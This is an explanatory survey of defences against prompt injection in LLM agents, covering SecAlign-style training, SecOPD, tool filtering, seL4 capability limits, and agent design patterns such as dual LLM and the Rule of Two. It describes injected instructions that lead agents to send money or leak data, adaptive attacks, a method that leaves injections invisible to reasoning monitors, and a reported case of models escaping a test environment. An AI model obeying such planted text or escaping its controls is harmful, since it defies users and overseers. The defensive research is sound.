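Training a model to ignore instructions in data seems to make it better, rather than worse, at handling text that merely contains commands, such as a recipe that a user wants to translate. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands more clearly, the undefended Llama model treated 16% of the first 50 commands as text to rewrite. The SecAlign version did so for 52%, but still mishandled almost half.

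### Meta-SecAlign: making the training work for agents

The SecAlign tests mostly used a single instruction and a short piece of data. Agents have longer inputs, with standing instructions from the developer followed by a request from the user. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model could barely work as an agent afterwards, with benign utility on AgentDojo falling from 59.8% to 6.2%.

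SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, that is often the user's request. One such model returned an empty answer when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The remedy was to put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data.

The second problem was that SecAlign's training answers came from an old OpenAI model, so training also taught the new model to imitate an outdated style. Meta-SecAlign instead has the model being trained write its own answers before training starts. Its response to the clean input becomes the desired answer, and its response to the planted instruction alone becomes the undesired one.

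Both changes were necessary, as these results for Llama 3.3 70B show.

| Training | Position of planted instruction | Source of answers | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | End | Old OpenAI model | 6.2% | 0% |
| First change only | Varied | Old OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Second change only | End | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
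| Varied position, newer answers | Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Varied | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Three versions stopped every attack, but only because the agent could do hardly anything. The attacks were static, and in all of these tests the software repeated the user's request after each tool result, which makes attacks less likely to work.

Utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5% because the original Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, and the training happened to fix this, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish. The gain did not extend to Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, whose utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. In a separate test of web browsing, the protected Llama model completed 22 of 37 tasks, one fewer than the original.

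The training data consisted of about 19,000 general examples, none of which came from agents, and training the 70-billion-parameter model took seven hours on eight GPUs. This is good evidence that one round of training can protect many applications, but it doesn't show that the protection is strong. GCG still succeeded against the protected 70B model 47.1% of the time on a simple text test, compared with 53.8% for SecAlign and 98.1% for the original model.

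### SecOPD: feedback on every word

DPO scores an answer as a whole, which is a problem when the answer is partly right. A model may summarise a bill correctly and then add a sentence the attacker asked for, so its answer is neither the desired nor the undesired one. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a single reward for the whole answer doesn't identify which words were wrong.

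SecOPD applies a method called on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers during training and a teacher scores every token. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. The model in training reads the attacked input and writes an answer. The teacher reads the clean input, without the planted instruction, and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The feedback on token t is

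Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | attacked input, earlier tokens)

where zₜ is the token, π is the model in training and π₀ is the teacher. If both give a word of the summary a probability of 0.6, the feedback is 0. Suppose the model then starts the attacker's sentence with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.0001. The feedback is about −8.5, so training makes that word much less likely. The teacher also sees the tokens already written, and might find the rest of the attacker's sentence quite natural once it has begun. Most of the penalty therefore probably falls on the point where the answer goes off course.

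The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B. The adaptive attack, PISmith, trains a separate attacker model against each defence and counts as successful if any of ten attempts works. "Reinforcement learning" refers to a version that gives one reward per answer.

| Training | Static attacks on text tasks | Adaptive attack on text tasks | Static attack on AgentDojo | AgentDojo benign utility | Average of seven utility tests |
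|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 88.1% |

(Meta-SecAlign's 5.5% on AgentDojo is higher than the 2.2% in its own paper. The setups seem to differ, since the undefended model's benign utility differs too.)

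The fall from 94.0% to 9.0% is large, but it comes from text tasks in which the attacker wants extra words in the answer. On tool use, about 45 of 949 attacks succeeded against SecOPD and about 52 against Meta-SecAlign, a difference that could easily be chance. That test was also static, so it doesn't show how SecOPD would do against an adaptive attack on an agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since combined this kind of token-by-token feedback with training on a wider variety of attacks.

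SecOPD may also make attacks harder to notice. It trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so the injection doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. A monitoring system that checks this reasoning for signs of an attack would have less evidence.

### Hardening a general model for one kind of job

A developer can also take a model that already follows instructions and train it to resist prompt injection in a narrow use. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how Bradshaw and Capitella, at the security company WithSecure, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples of questions about emails and articles. Many of the examples contained planted instructions, which the correct answers did not follow. Training took about 30 minutes. They marked the data with ordinary text instead of reserved tokens, so an application that uses the model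 has to block those markers in its input.

The original model resisted 64% of the attacks in Bradshaw and Capitella's test set, and the fine-tuned model resisted all of them. The test attacks resembled the training attacks, and the researchers expect the model to remain vulnerable to other kinds. They didn't check whether fine-tuning had made the model worse at other tasks, although a decline would matter less to a developer who only needs it to answer questions about emails.

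This result helps interpret the re-test of Jatmo, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed every injection after training on a narrow set of clean examples. Llama 3 8B was also an instruction-tuned model with narrow training, but its training examples included attacks and correct responses to them. That may explain the different results, though the models and attacks differed too much for a firm conclusion.

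### The application has to label the data

All of these methods depend on the application to mark which text is instruction and which is data. Chen and colleagues limit SecAlign to cases where the two are clearly separate. For Meta-SecAlign, they assume that the agent knows how far to trust each input. *SecOPD* states that its method cannot secure agents that have to work this out from context.

Labelling is easy in a fixed application. The developer of a bill summariser writes the instruction once, and the software puts every bill in the data section. Mistakes are more likely in a general assistant. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the email gets the user's label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that such mistakes matter more after training on a hierarchy, because the model has learned to give extra weight to anything with a privileged label, including an attacker's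 text.

Correct labels don't solve the problem when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. "Pay this bill" requires only facts from the document, but "do whatever this letter asks" requires the agent to follow its instructions. If the application labels the letter as data, a perfectly trained model will do nothing. If it labels the letter as instruction, anyone who can add a line to the letter can direct the agent with the user's authority. The user may also want the agent to follow one paragraph and ignore another, which a single label for the whole letter can't express.

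*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for work of this kind. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and each includes at least one third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. Whether to trust an instruction often depends on where it appears. For example, a button on a shop's own page deserves more trust than a sentence in a customer review.

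Li and colleagues consider Meta-SecAlign's protected 70B model the most practical of the ten defences they tested. It completed 55.0% of these tasks when there was no attack, and static attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The original Llama model completed only 10.0% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 11.9% of the time, so the training reduced the attack success rate by only about three percentage points. The reduction may be small partly because the original model was too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

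The 55.0% is also evidence that the trained model still follows some instructions in its data, since a model that ignored them all should have failed nearly all of these tasks. Following some of them makes the model useful for open-ended work but also leaves it open to attack.

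## Removing the tools a task does not need

Even the best-trained models in these tests obeyed some of the instructions planted in their data. Developers who restrict tools expect some attacks to succeed, so they limit what an agent can do once an attacker has fooled it.

### The case for a limit outside the model

Removing tools that a task does not need applies the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the authority its job needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published it in 1975 as one of eight design principles for secure systems. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should apply these principles to agents, because nobody understands how language models reason well enough to guarantee what they will do.

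A limit on an agent's tools holds however the attacker words the injection and whichever model runs the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that some models refuse most injections on their own, but that this protection may be lost when the model is changed. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a longer-term argument by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that control over more capable models should rest on limits proved to hold, because testing a limit against known attacks reveals little about the attacks such models may find.

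People use agents for their flexibility, and according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this tempts developers to give an agent a wide range of tools from the start. The paper lists five places where a developer can apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data that comes back, and the authority an agent passes on to a helper. Removing tools is the first and coarsest of these. The paper also recommends counting the legitimate calls a limit blocks as well as the attacks it prevents.

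### Three ways to set the limit

The simplest limit is an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that the developer fixes before anyone uses the agent. A program that just summarises bills needs only the file-reading tool on its list. But the banking assistant also pays bills, so a single list for all its work has to include the money-sending tool, and an injected instruction could then trigger that tool during a summary. The developer can avoid this by offering separate "summarise" and "pay" functions, each with its own list.

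*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a healthcare system that divides report writing this way, and recommends giving each agent only the tools chosen for its objective. The new workflow, which also included other controls, reduced attack success for every model tested. It did not reduce attacks that altered a diagnosis through the data fields, because these don't need an extra tool.

A tool filter has the model choose a new list of tools for each request. Before the assistant opens the bill, the software gives the model the request "summarise this bill" and descriptions of the four tools, and asks which are relevant. The model should choose only the file-reading tool, and the software then removes the other three for the rest of the task. The attacker cannot influence the choice, because the model has not read the bill yet. If the user next asks to pay the bill, the assistant gets a different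 list. The weakness is that the model can choose badly, either leaving in a tool the attacker can use or removing one the assistant needs to finish its work.

The third way is to enforce the list in the operating system, below the agent. Alhindi does this with seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every program can reach. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and researchers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. A program on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references to particular resources. While summarising the bill, the assistant would hold a capability only for the file-reading tool. If the hijacked model issued a call to send money, the kernel would block it.

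An operating system can enforce limits on an agent's capabilities, but the developer or the model still has to choose which ones to grant. The limits hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's own program. Most agent frameworks run all their agents and tools in a single process, so an attacker who took over that process would have every tool in it.

### Why the tool filter works on AgentDojo

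Debenedetti and colleagues included the tool filter among the defences in the original AgentDojo tests. With GPT-4o as the agent, it reduced attack success from about 48% with no defence to 7.5%. The attack was a static message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

They explain that many user tasks only need to read data, while the attacker usually needs to change something or send something out. For example, an agent asked to summarise recent emails needs a tool that reads email but not one that sends it. Once the filter has removed the sending tool, the agent cannot forward a security code to the attacker, even if it follows the attacker's instructions.

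AgentDojo's tools divide fairly cleanly into those that only read the user's own data and those that change something or send something out. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, sorted the benchmark's 69 distinct tools by hand and put 44 in the first group and 24 in the second. The remaining tool reads web pages, but an agent can also leak data with it by putting the data into the address it requests.

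Shavit tested whether reading tools can safely go unchecked, using a program that compares each tool call with a plan made from the user's request. When the program skipped calls to all 44 reading tools, the share of attacks that reached a harmful step stayed at 2.0%. When it also skipped web requests, the share rose to 5.8%. A developer who wants to treat reading as safe therefore has to check that a "reading" tool can't send information to an outsider.

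In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack. If the filter stopped every other attack and these succeeded at GPT-4o's usual rate of 48%, overall attack success would be about 8% (0.17 × 0.48), which is close to the measured 7.5%. The calculation is rough because some attacks are harder than others, but it suggests that the filter removed most of the tools it could usefully remove. Most of the attacks that still succeeded probably used only tools the task needed, so a better list of tools would not have stopped them.

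The benchmark also starts every task with a clean context, which helps the filter. Debenedetti's team points out that in a longer conversation, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait until the user requests something that needs the same tool as the attack. An instruction in the bill would do no harm during the summary, but might redirect the user's rent payment ten minutes later. Clearing the context between tasks would prevent this, but the assistant would forget the earlier conversation.

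### Later measurements

Three later papers give figures for the same filter, all against static attacks. Shavit's result is close to the original 7.5% but doesn't independently confirm it, because Shavit recalculated it from GPT-4o runs that AgentDojo's makers had published, using 76 of the 97 user tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a slightly newer version of GPT-4o and reported each setting separately. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, on the banking setting only, running the 144 attacked cases twice and the 16 user tasks three times.

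In each cell, the first figure is for the agent with no defence and the second is for the agent with the tool filter.

| Test | Setting | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, GPT-4o (May 2024) | All four | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% | 51.0% → 56.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o (August 2024) | Banking | 49.3% → 15.3% | 87.5% → 68.8% | 78.5% → 65.3% |
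| | Slack | 74.3% → 6.7% | 95.2% → 76.2% | 62.9% → 49.5% |
| | Travel | 27.1% → 10.7% | 75.0% → 75.0% | 55.7% → 66.4% |
| | Workspace | 26.7% → 2.9% | 77.5% → 65.0% | 38.3% → 59.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B | Banking | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% | 64.9% → 49.7% |

The filter reduced attack success by at least 60% in every row. The results for utility are less consistent. Shavit's figures show no loss, while Yu's team found that the agent with the filter failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. The team also found that, under attack, the filtered agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one.

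### Why the results differ

Most of the gap between Shavit's results and those of Yu's team seems to come from the setting rather than the model. On banking, GPT-4o and Gemma performed similarly, with attack success of 15% and 12% and benign utility falling by 19 and 21 points. Banking is a difficult setting for this defence. Yu and colleagues observe that seven of its nine attacker goals depend on who receives a transfer. Some of the user's tasks, such as paying a bill or sending a refund, also require a transfer, so the filter has to leave the transfer tool in place.

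In the workspace setting, a typical user asks how many appointments are in the calendar, while the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outsider. The two tasks have little in common, and the tool filter cut attack success to 2.9%.

Travel fits the pattern less well. Its tasks lost no utility, but 10.7% of attacks still succeeded. One reason may be that one of the seven attacker goals is to make the agent recommend a particular place to visit, which it can do in its answer without calling any tool. That goal accounts for 20 of the 140 travel cases, so it could explain all 15 successes if most of those attacks worked, but Zhang's team did not report results by goal.

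Yu's team attributes the loss of utility to filtering the tools only once for the whole task, which sometimes removes a tool that the agent turns out to need. Some newer systems filter more often. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) mentions one called AgenTRIM, which limits the tools available at each step.

The filter's apparent effect on utility also depends on how good the undefended agent is. In Zhang's results, pooled across the four settings, benign utility is 82% without the filter and 70% with it. In Shavit's, it is 67% without the filter and 70% with it. The difference may arise because a short list of tools helps a weaker agent avoid mistakes, which offsets the tasks it loses, while a stronger agent gains nothing from a short list and still can't work without a tool it needs. If so, the filter will appear to reduce utility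 more as agents improve, unless models also get better at choosing the list. They have room to improve, since GPT-5.2, a newer model, left out a needed tool in about 15% of tasks when Shavit had it plan from the request alone.

Some models are much worse at choosing which tools to keep. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports results for the filter with three agent models. Two of them completed 72% and 73% of tasks with no attack, and attacks succeeded 5.6% and 7.0% of the time on average. The third completed 6% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. This could happen if a model writes its list of tools in the wrong format, because the software would then remove nearly every tool.

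These tests may also overstate how well the filter works, because Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

Even so, the filter compares well with the other simple defences that come with AgentDojo. In Shavit's recalculation, repeating the user's request after every tool call left attack success at 25%, and marking outside text with special symbols left it at 40%. A classifier that looks for injections cut it to 8%, but the agent then completed only 42% of its tasks.

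### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

The software can enforce a list of allowed tools by hiding the others from the model, as the tool filter does, or by showing the model every tool and refusing calls to those that aren't on the list. Shavit tested the second approach with lists written by GPT-5.2. The lists contained, on average, 4 of the 11 to 28 tools available in each setting. About 10% of attacks succeeded, and the software blocked at least one call in 16% of the tasks without an attack.

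Those figures come from replaying old runs and checking which calls the list would have blocked. A real agent might respond to a refusal by trying another approach, which could help the user or the attacker. An agent that never sees the extra tools may do better than the replay suggests, because it plans with the tools it has. Shavit thinks this could be why the tool filter reduced performance so little on the same tasks.

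### The seL4 experiment

The tool filter chooses a list of tools and then applies it, so a poor result could come from either step. Alhindi's experiment, from November 2026, separates the two steps by giving the agent a nearly ideal list. AgentDojo includes a reference solution for each user task, a sequence of function calls that completes it. Alhindi allowed the agent exactly the functions in that solution and had the seL4 kernel enforce the limit.

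The agent ran inside seL4, and AgentDojo's simulated bank and Slack workspace ran outside it. A call worked like this:

1. The model asks for a function, such as the one that sends money.
2. The agent's program tries to use its capability for that function. If it has none, the kernel refuses and nothing further happens.
3. If it has one, a small program inside seL4 returns a signed ticket naming the function and the agent that called it.
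4. AgentDojo's software checks the ticket and runs the function once.

Alhindi ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each of the 249 attacked cases and 37 user tasks in the banking and Slack settings. In a control version, the agent ran on seL4 with a capability for every function. The prompt was identical in both versions and included every function, so only the capabilities differed.

With every function available, attacks succeeded in 358 of 747 runs (48%). This was close to the 52% on ordinary AgentDojo, so moving to seL4 made little difference by itself. With only the task's own functions, attacks succeeded in 52 runs (7%). The model tried 2,095 times to call functions it did not have, and the kernel refused every call.

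Alhindi then looked at what happened under the restricted list to the 358 attacks that had succeeded in the control version:

- In 233 of them, the kernel refused a function that the attack needed.
- Another 90 failed without any such refusal, for example because the model ignored the injection this time.
- The other 35 succeeded again, using only functions the task was allowed.

Another 17 attacks failed in the control version but succeeded under the restricted list, bringing the total to 52. These also used only permitted functions. In about half of all the successes, the agent sent money to the attacker during a task that needed the money-sending function to pay a bill.

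### What the restriction cost

The restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks without an attack, while the control version completed 68%. Under attack, the rates were 43% and 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 for both), but with only 37 different tasks, a real loss of ten points could easily go undetected.

The loss occurred even though the list contained everything each task needed. Alhindi explains that a task could fail when the model tried to call a function the task didn't need and the kernel blocked the call. Hiding the forbidden functions might have prevented some of these failures, but it would also have changed the prompt and made the experiment harder to interpret.

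Alhindi acknowledges that the reference solutions make this a best case. In practice, nobody has the solution before the agent starts. A developer who had to choose functions without knowing the task would probably allow more of them, and more attacks would get through.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for the same two settings, the tool filter cut attack success from 60% to 12%, a reduction of about 80%, compared with about 85% for Alhindi's ideal list. But the filter reduced benign utility by 19 points, about twice as much as the ideal list did. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's mistakes in choosing tools lead to more unfinished work rather than many more successful attacks.

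### An attacker who controls the agent completely

A fooled model doesn't always carry out an attack competently, so the 7% is partly due to GPT-4o-mini's limitations. To find out what the capabilities could prevent on their own, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did the user's task and, as soon as the injected text appeared, made every call the attacker's goal required.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded with every function available | Blocked by the restricted list | Not blocked |
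|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 97 (68%) | 46 |
| Slack | 105 of 105 | 84 (80%) | 21 |
| Both | 248 of 249 | 181 (73%) | 67 |

All 67 successful attacks used only functions allowed for the task. Banking did worse than Slack here, as it did with the tool filter.

For anyone who assumes that the model will follow injected instructions, the 73% of attacks that require a function the agent doesn't have matter more than the fall in attack success to 7%. A more persuasive injection, or a model more likely to follow it, could raise attack success above 7%, but in these cases and with these tool lists it could not go above about 27%. No training method described so far sets such a limit. Lowering the limit further would take rules on the arguments of each call, such as who may receive a payment.

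### How much the operating system adds

An ordinary program that checked every call against the same list would have refused the same 2,095 calls. When the attacker can only plant text and the agent can only call tools, what is on the list probably matters much more than what enforces it.

The kernel matters when an agent can run code, or when an attacker has compromised the agent's software through a malicious plugin. Alhindi gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the proxy software that was their only way out. The developers had limited what the models could do, but the software enforcing the limit failed. A small kernel with a mathematical proof leaves far fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

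Alhindi's prototype doesn't yet have that guarantee. The proofs cover only particular configurations of seL4, and the prototype, a debugging version on an emulated processor, isn't one of them. Alhindi did not measure its speed. Most existing agent frameworks can't run directly on seL4, so a developer would have to rewrite the agent or accept weaker isolation.

The design is easiest to use when the developer knows the agent's job in advance, because the capabilities are built into the system before it starts. For example, Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a firm's suppliers. A general banking assistant would need software that grants and withdraws capabilities for each request. seL4 allows this, but Alhindi left it for future work.

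### Whether newer models still need the restriction

All of these results come from agents that obey injections easily. When Shavit tried to repeat the AgentDojo attack on GPT-5.2, the model read the injected text in all 20 runs and never followed it, so there was nothing for a restriction to improve. Twenty runs with one static attack is weak evidence, since a model that obeyed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of never obeying in 20 runs. But the result raises the question of whether a defence that lowers utility by 10 or 20 points is worth having.

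Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the value of the tasks it makes fail. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves a poisoned bill and that a successful attack costs $500. If the model obeys the bill's instructions 48% of the time, attacks cost an average of $240 per 1,000 tasks. A restriction that stopped every attack but made 100 of those 1,000 tasks fail would be worthwhile if each failed task was worth less than $2.40. If the model obeys 1% of the time, attacks cost an average of $5 per 1,000 tasks, and the threshold falls to five cents.

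These numbers are invented, and attackers would send more poisoned bills if they found that the bills worked. The calculation is also very different for "summarise this bill", because that task needs only the file-reading tool. The user loses nothing when the other tools are removed, however rarely the model follows injected instructions.

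## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions

After developers remove unneeded tools, the banking assistant still reads the bill and then decides what to do next with the tools it has left. Developers can also change this agent loop so that the assistant chooses its actions before it reads the bill, or so that a model that never reads the bill chooses them.

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommended building agents for particular applications, so that they cannot do arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents, which hold powerful tools and take on any task while reading untrusted text, are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. Better models and attack detectors may make such agents safer, but cannot guarantee it. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent,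 since small changes to a picture can still fool a classifier after more than a decade of research. Language models have become much harder to fool since then, but a low attack success rate in tests still doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. This covers the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data, or text that later misleads another agent. In the earlier formula, the developer assumes that p, the probability that the model obeys, is 1. The programmer Simon Willison, in a review of the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, also recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into the model's input controls everything the model then writes.

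OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a less strict version of the principle. It advises companies to stop untrusted content from authorising consequential actions "independently", so an agent could still act on a document after a separate approval.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner's team describes six designs, ordered roughly from least to most flexible. The last is a special case because it deals with injections in the user's own message.

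In the **action-selector** pattern, the model responds to a request by choosing from a fixed list of actions, and it never sees the result. A customer who asks for the latest bill gets a link to it, but the model doesn't read the bill. The developer has to write every action in advance, sometimes with blanks for the model to fill in. An attacker can't influence the model by planting text in a document, because no document reaches it. The pattern suits help desks and simple commands, but not tasks that require reading a document, such as summarising a bill.

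**Plan-then-execute** lets the model use what its tools return, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss's address. A poisoned calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

A plan is stricter than the tool filter because it fixes not only the set of tools but also their order and any arguments the user supplied. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends going further and giving the agent only the tool for the current step. While adding up a total, for example, the agent has a calculator but can't yet send email.

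This pattern suits jobs whose steps follow from the request, as they do for most email and calendar tasks. It offers less protection when the planned commands are powerful. An assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive. The agent also has to follow its plan even if the first step shows that the plan was wrong. Del Rosario's team describes agents that can revise their plans, but if the planner reads tool results to do so, an attacker may be able to influence the new plan.

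**Map-reduce**, named after a method of splitting a large computation into many small ones, uses a separate model with no tools to read each untrusted item. If a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice, and a second stage emails the files marked "yes". The developer fixes the question and the possible answers. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done that by making it look like an invoice, and the file can't affect how the agent treats any other file. The pattern suits sorting or scoring many separate items, such as CVs. An attacker who can submit many items can influence many answers, so the second stage must still work when some answers are false.

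Willison proposed the more general **dual LLM** pattern in 2023. A privileged model calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. For "pay this bill", they would work like this:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the payee's account number and the amount.
2. The quarantined model reads the bill, and its answers go into two variables, PAYEE and AMOUNT.
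3. The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. It writes a call that sends AMOUNT to PAYEE.
4. Ordinary software fills in the values and makes the call.

The only model that reads the bill has no email tool, so it cannot follow an instruction in the bill to email the customer's transactions to a stranger. The attacker can still supply a false account number. Beurer-Kellner et al. apply this pattern in five of their ten case studies, including a booking assistant and an email assistant. The pattern works when the privileged model can pass values along without reading them, and fails when the next step depends on the text's content.

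In **code-then-execute**, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. Programs can contain loops, so this pattern suits requests such as "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", where the agent doesn't know at the start how many emails to send. The model finishes the program before any untrusted data arrives. An attacker can still alter the values that pass through the program, and can change which branch runs if the program branches on one of those values. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, also tracks where each value came from.

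**Context minimisation** is for cases where the user is hostile or has unknowingly pasted in an attacker's text. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. An attacker can still influence the query. If a chatbot answers questions from medicine leaflets, a manipulated query could leave out a warning. The pattern suits chatbots that answer questions from data the developer trusts.

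### A narrow job: customer service

One case study is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about products and opening hours, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. The shop supplies the chatbot's reference material, and Beurer-Kellner's team assumes that this includes no customer reviews, so most of the risk is in the customer's message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting text that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it in a link to the attacker's website. Customers may also try to make the chatbot write something embarrassing so they can publish a screenshot.

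A simple defence is a classifier that rejects messages about anything other than furniture. But it classifies each message as a whole, so an attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated instruction.

A stricter design combines the action selector with context minimisation. The developer lists the requests that customers are likely to make. The software compares numerical representations of the meaning of each message and each listed request, and runs a listed request if the message is similar enough. It then discards the message, so a model that tidies up the answer sees only the listed request and the shop's data. A manipulated message might match the wrong request, but the developer has listed only requests that are safe to run. The shop still has to check the customer's identity before it cancels an order.

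The main drawback is that the chatbot does not answer questions the developer did not foresee. A shop can probably accept that, since its staff can answer them.

### An open job: software engineering

A coding agent reads online documentation, installs packages and changes code. Any page or package it reads could lead it to add a security flaw or leak a password. Asking the programmer to approve each sensitive action removes much of the benefit of automation and can still miss attacks. For example, a hijacked agent could add a reference to a malicious package, which the programmer might then install when the program fails to run.

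The safest design that Beurer-Kellner's team could suggest for a coding agent is a dual LLM with a strict format. A quarantined model reads the documentation and produces a formal list of the functions it describes, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent receives the list without the explanations or examples, which makes it less useful. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because 30 characters are enough for a function name that suggests a destructive command.

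Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, remove free text altogether. Their quarantined model can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. They tested this on three jobs:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined model gives each product review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The shopping agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
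- **Scheduling a meeting.** The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and picks the times they suggest from a fixed set of slots.
- **Fixing a software bug.** The quarantined model reads the bug report and explores the code. It returns a category from a list of common bug types, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that never sees the report writes three possible repair plans, and a model that has seen it returns the number of the best one.

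In each cell, the first figure is for the undefended agent and the second is for the defended one.

| Job | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The attacks were static, but the zeros don't depend on the attack's wording, because no sentence from the attacker reaches the model that acts. A false review can still earn a high score, and a false bug report can point to the wrong lines. Jacob and colleagues count this as misinformation rather than prompt injection and don't claim to prevent it.

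The two jobs that fit into a few fields lost nothing, while the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob's team attributes this loss to the explanations in real bug reports, which often matter for the repair. Choosing the fields for this job also took a lot of testing.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tried to recover the lost performance by letting a little free text through. When they blocked all communication from the quarantined model, GPT-5.2 fixed none of 232 bugs, because the model doing the repairs had no description of the problem. In *Twin Agent*, the quarantined model reads the bug report and follows the repair, and at each step it can send a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector screens. The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as the undefended agent's 61.2%, and no static attack succeeded. It cost about twice as much to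 run.

The team then tested an adaptive attack. They optimised hints against the repairing model and used an injection to make the other model copy them out. The attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). When the researchers reran each of those 11 cases five times, it never succeeded, so success seems to depend partly on luck. An attacker who can file many bug reports could therefore still succeed. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their design relies on short injections rarely fooling a strong model, so security again depends on how the model behaves.

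OpenAI suggests letting the coding agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, and using separate rules to block unapproved packages. A hijacked agent can still propose a harmful change, but that change doesn't reach the live product without further review.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check that developers can apply to any of these designs. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

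- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check. Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar list of dangerous combinations, was one inspiration for the rule.

Suppose an attacker wants to use an email assistant to steal messages. To prevent this, the developer can let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. When the banking assistant summarises a bill, it can satisfy the rule by running without the ability to send money or email. It needs all three properties to pay the bill, so the rule calls for a person to approve the payment.

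During a session, an agent can also change which two properties it has. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

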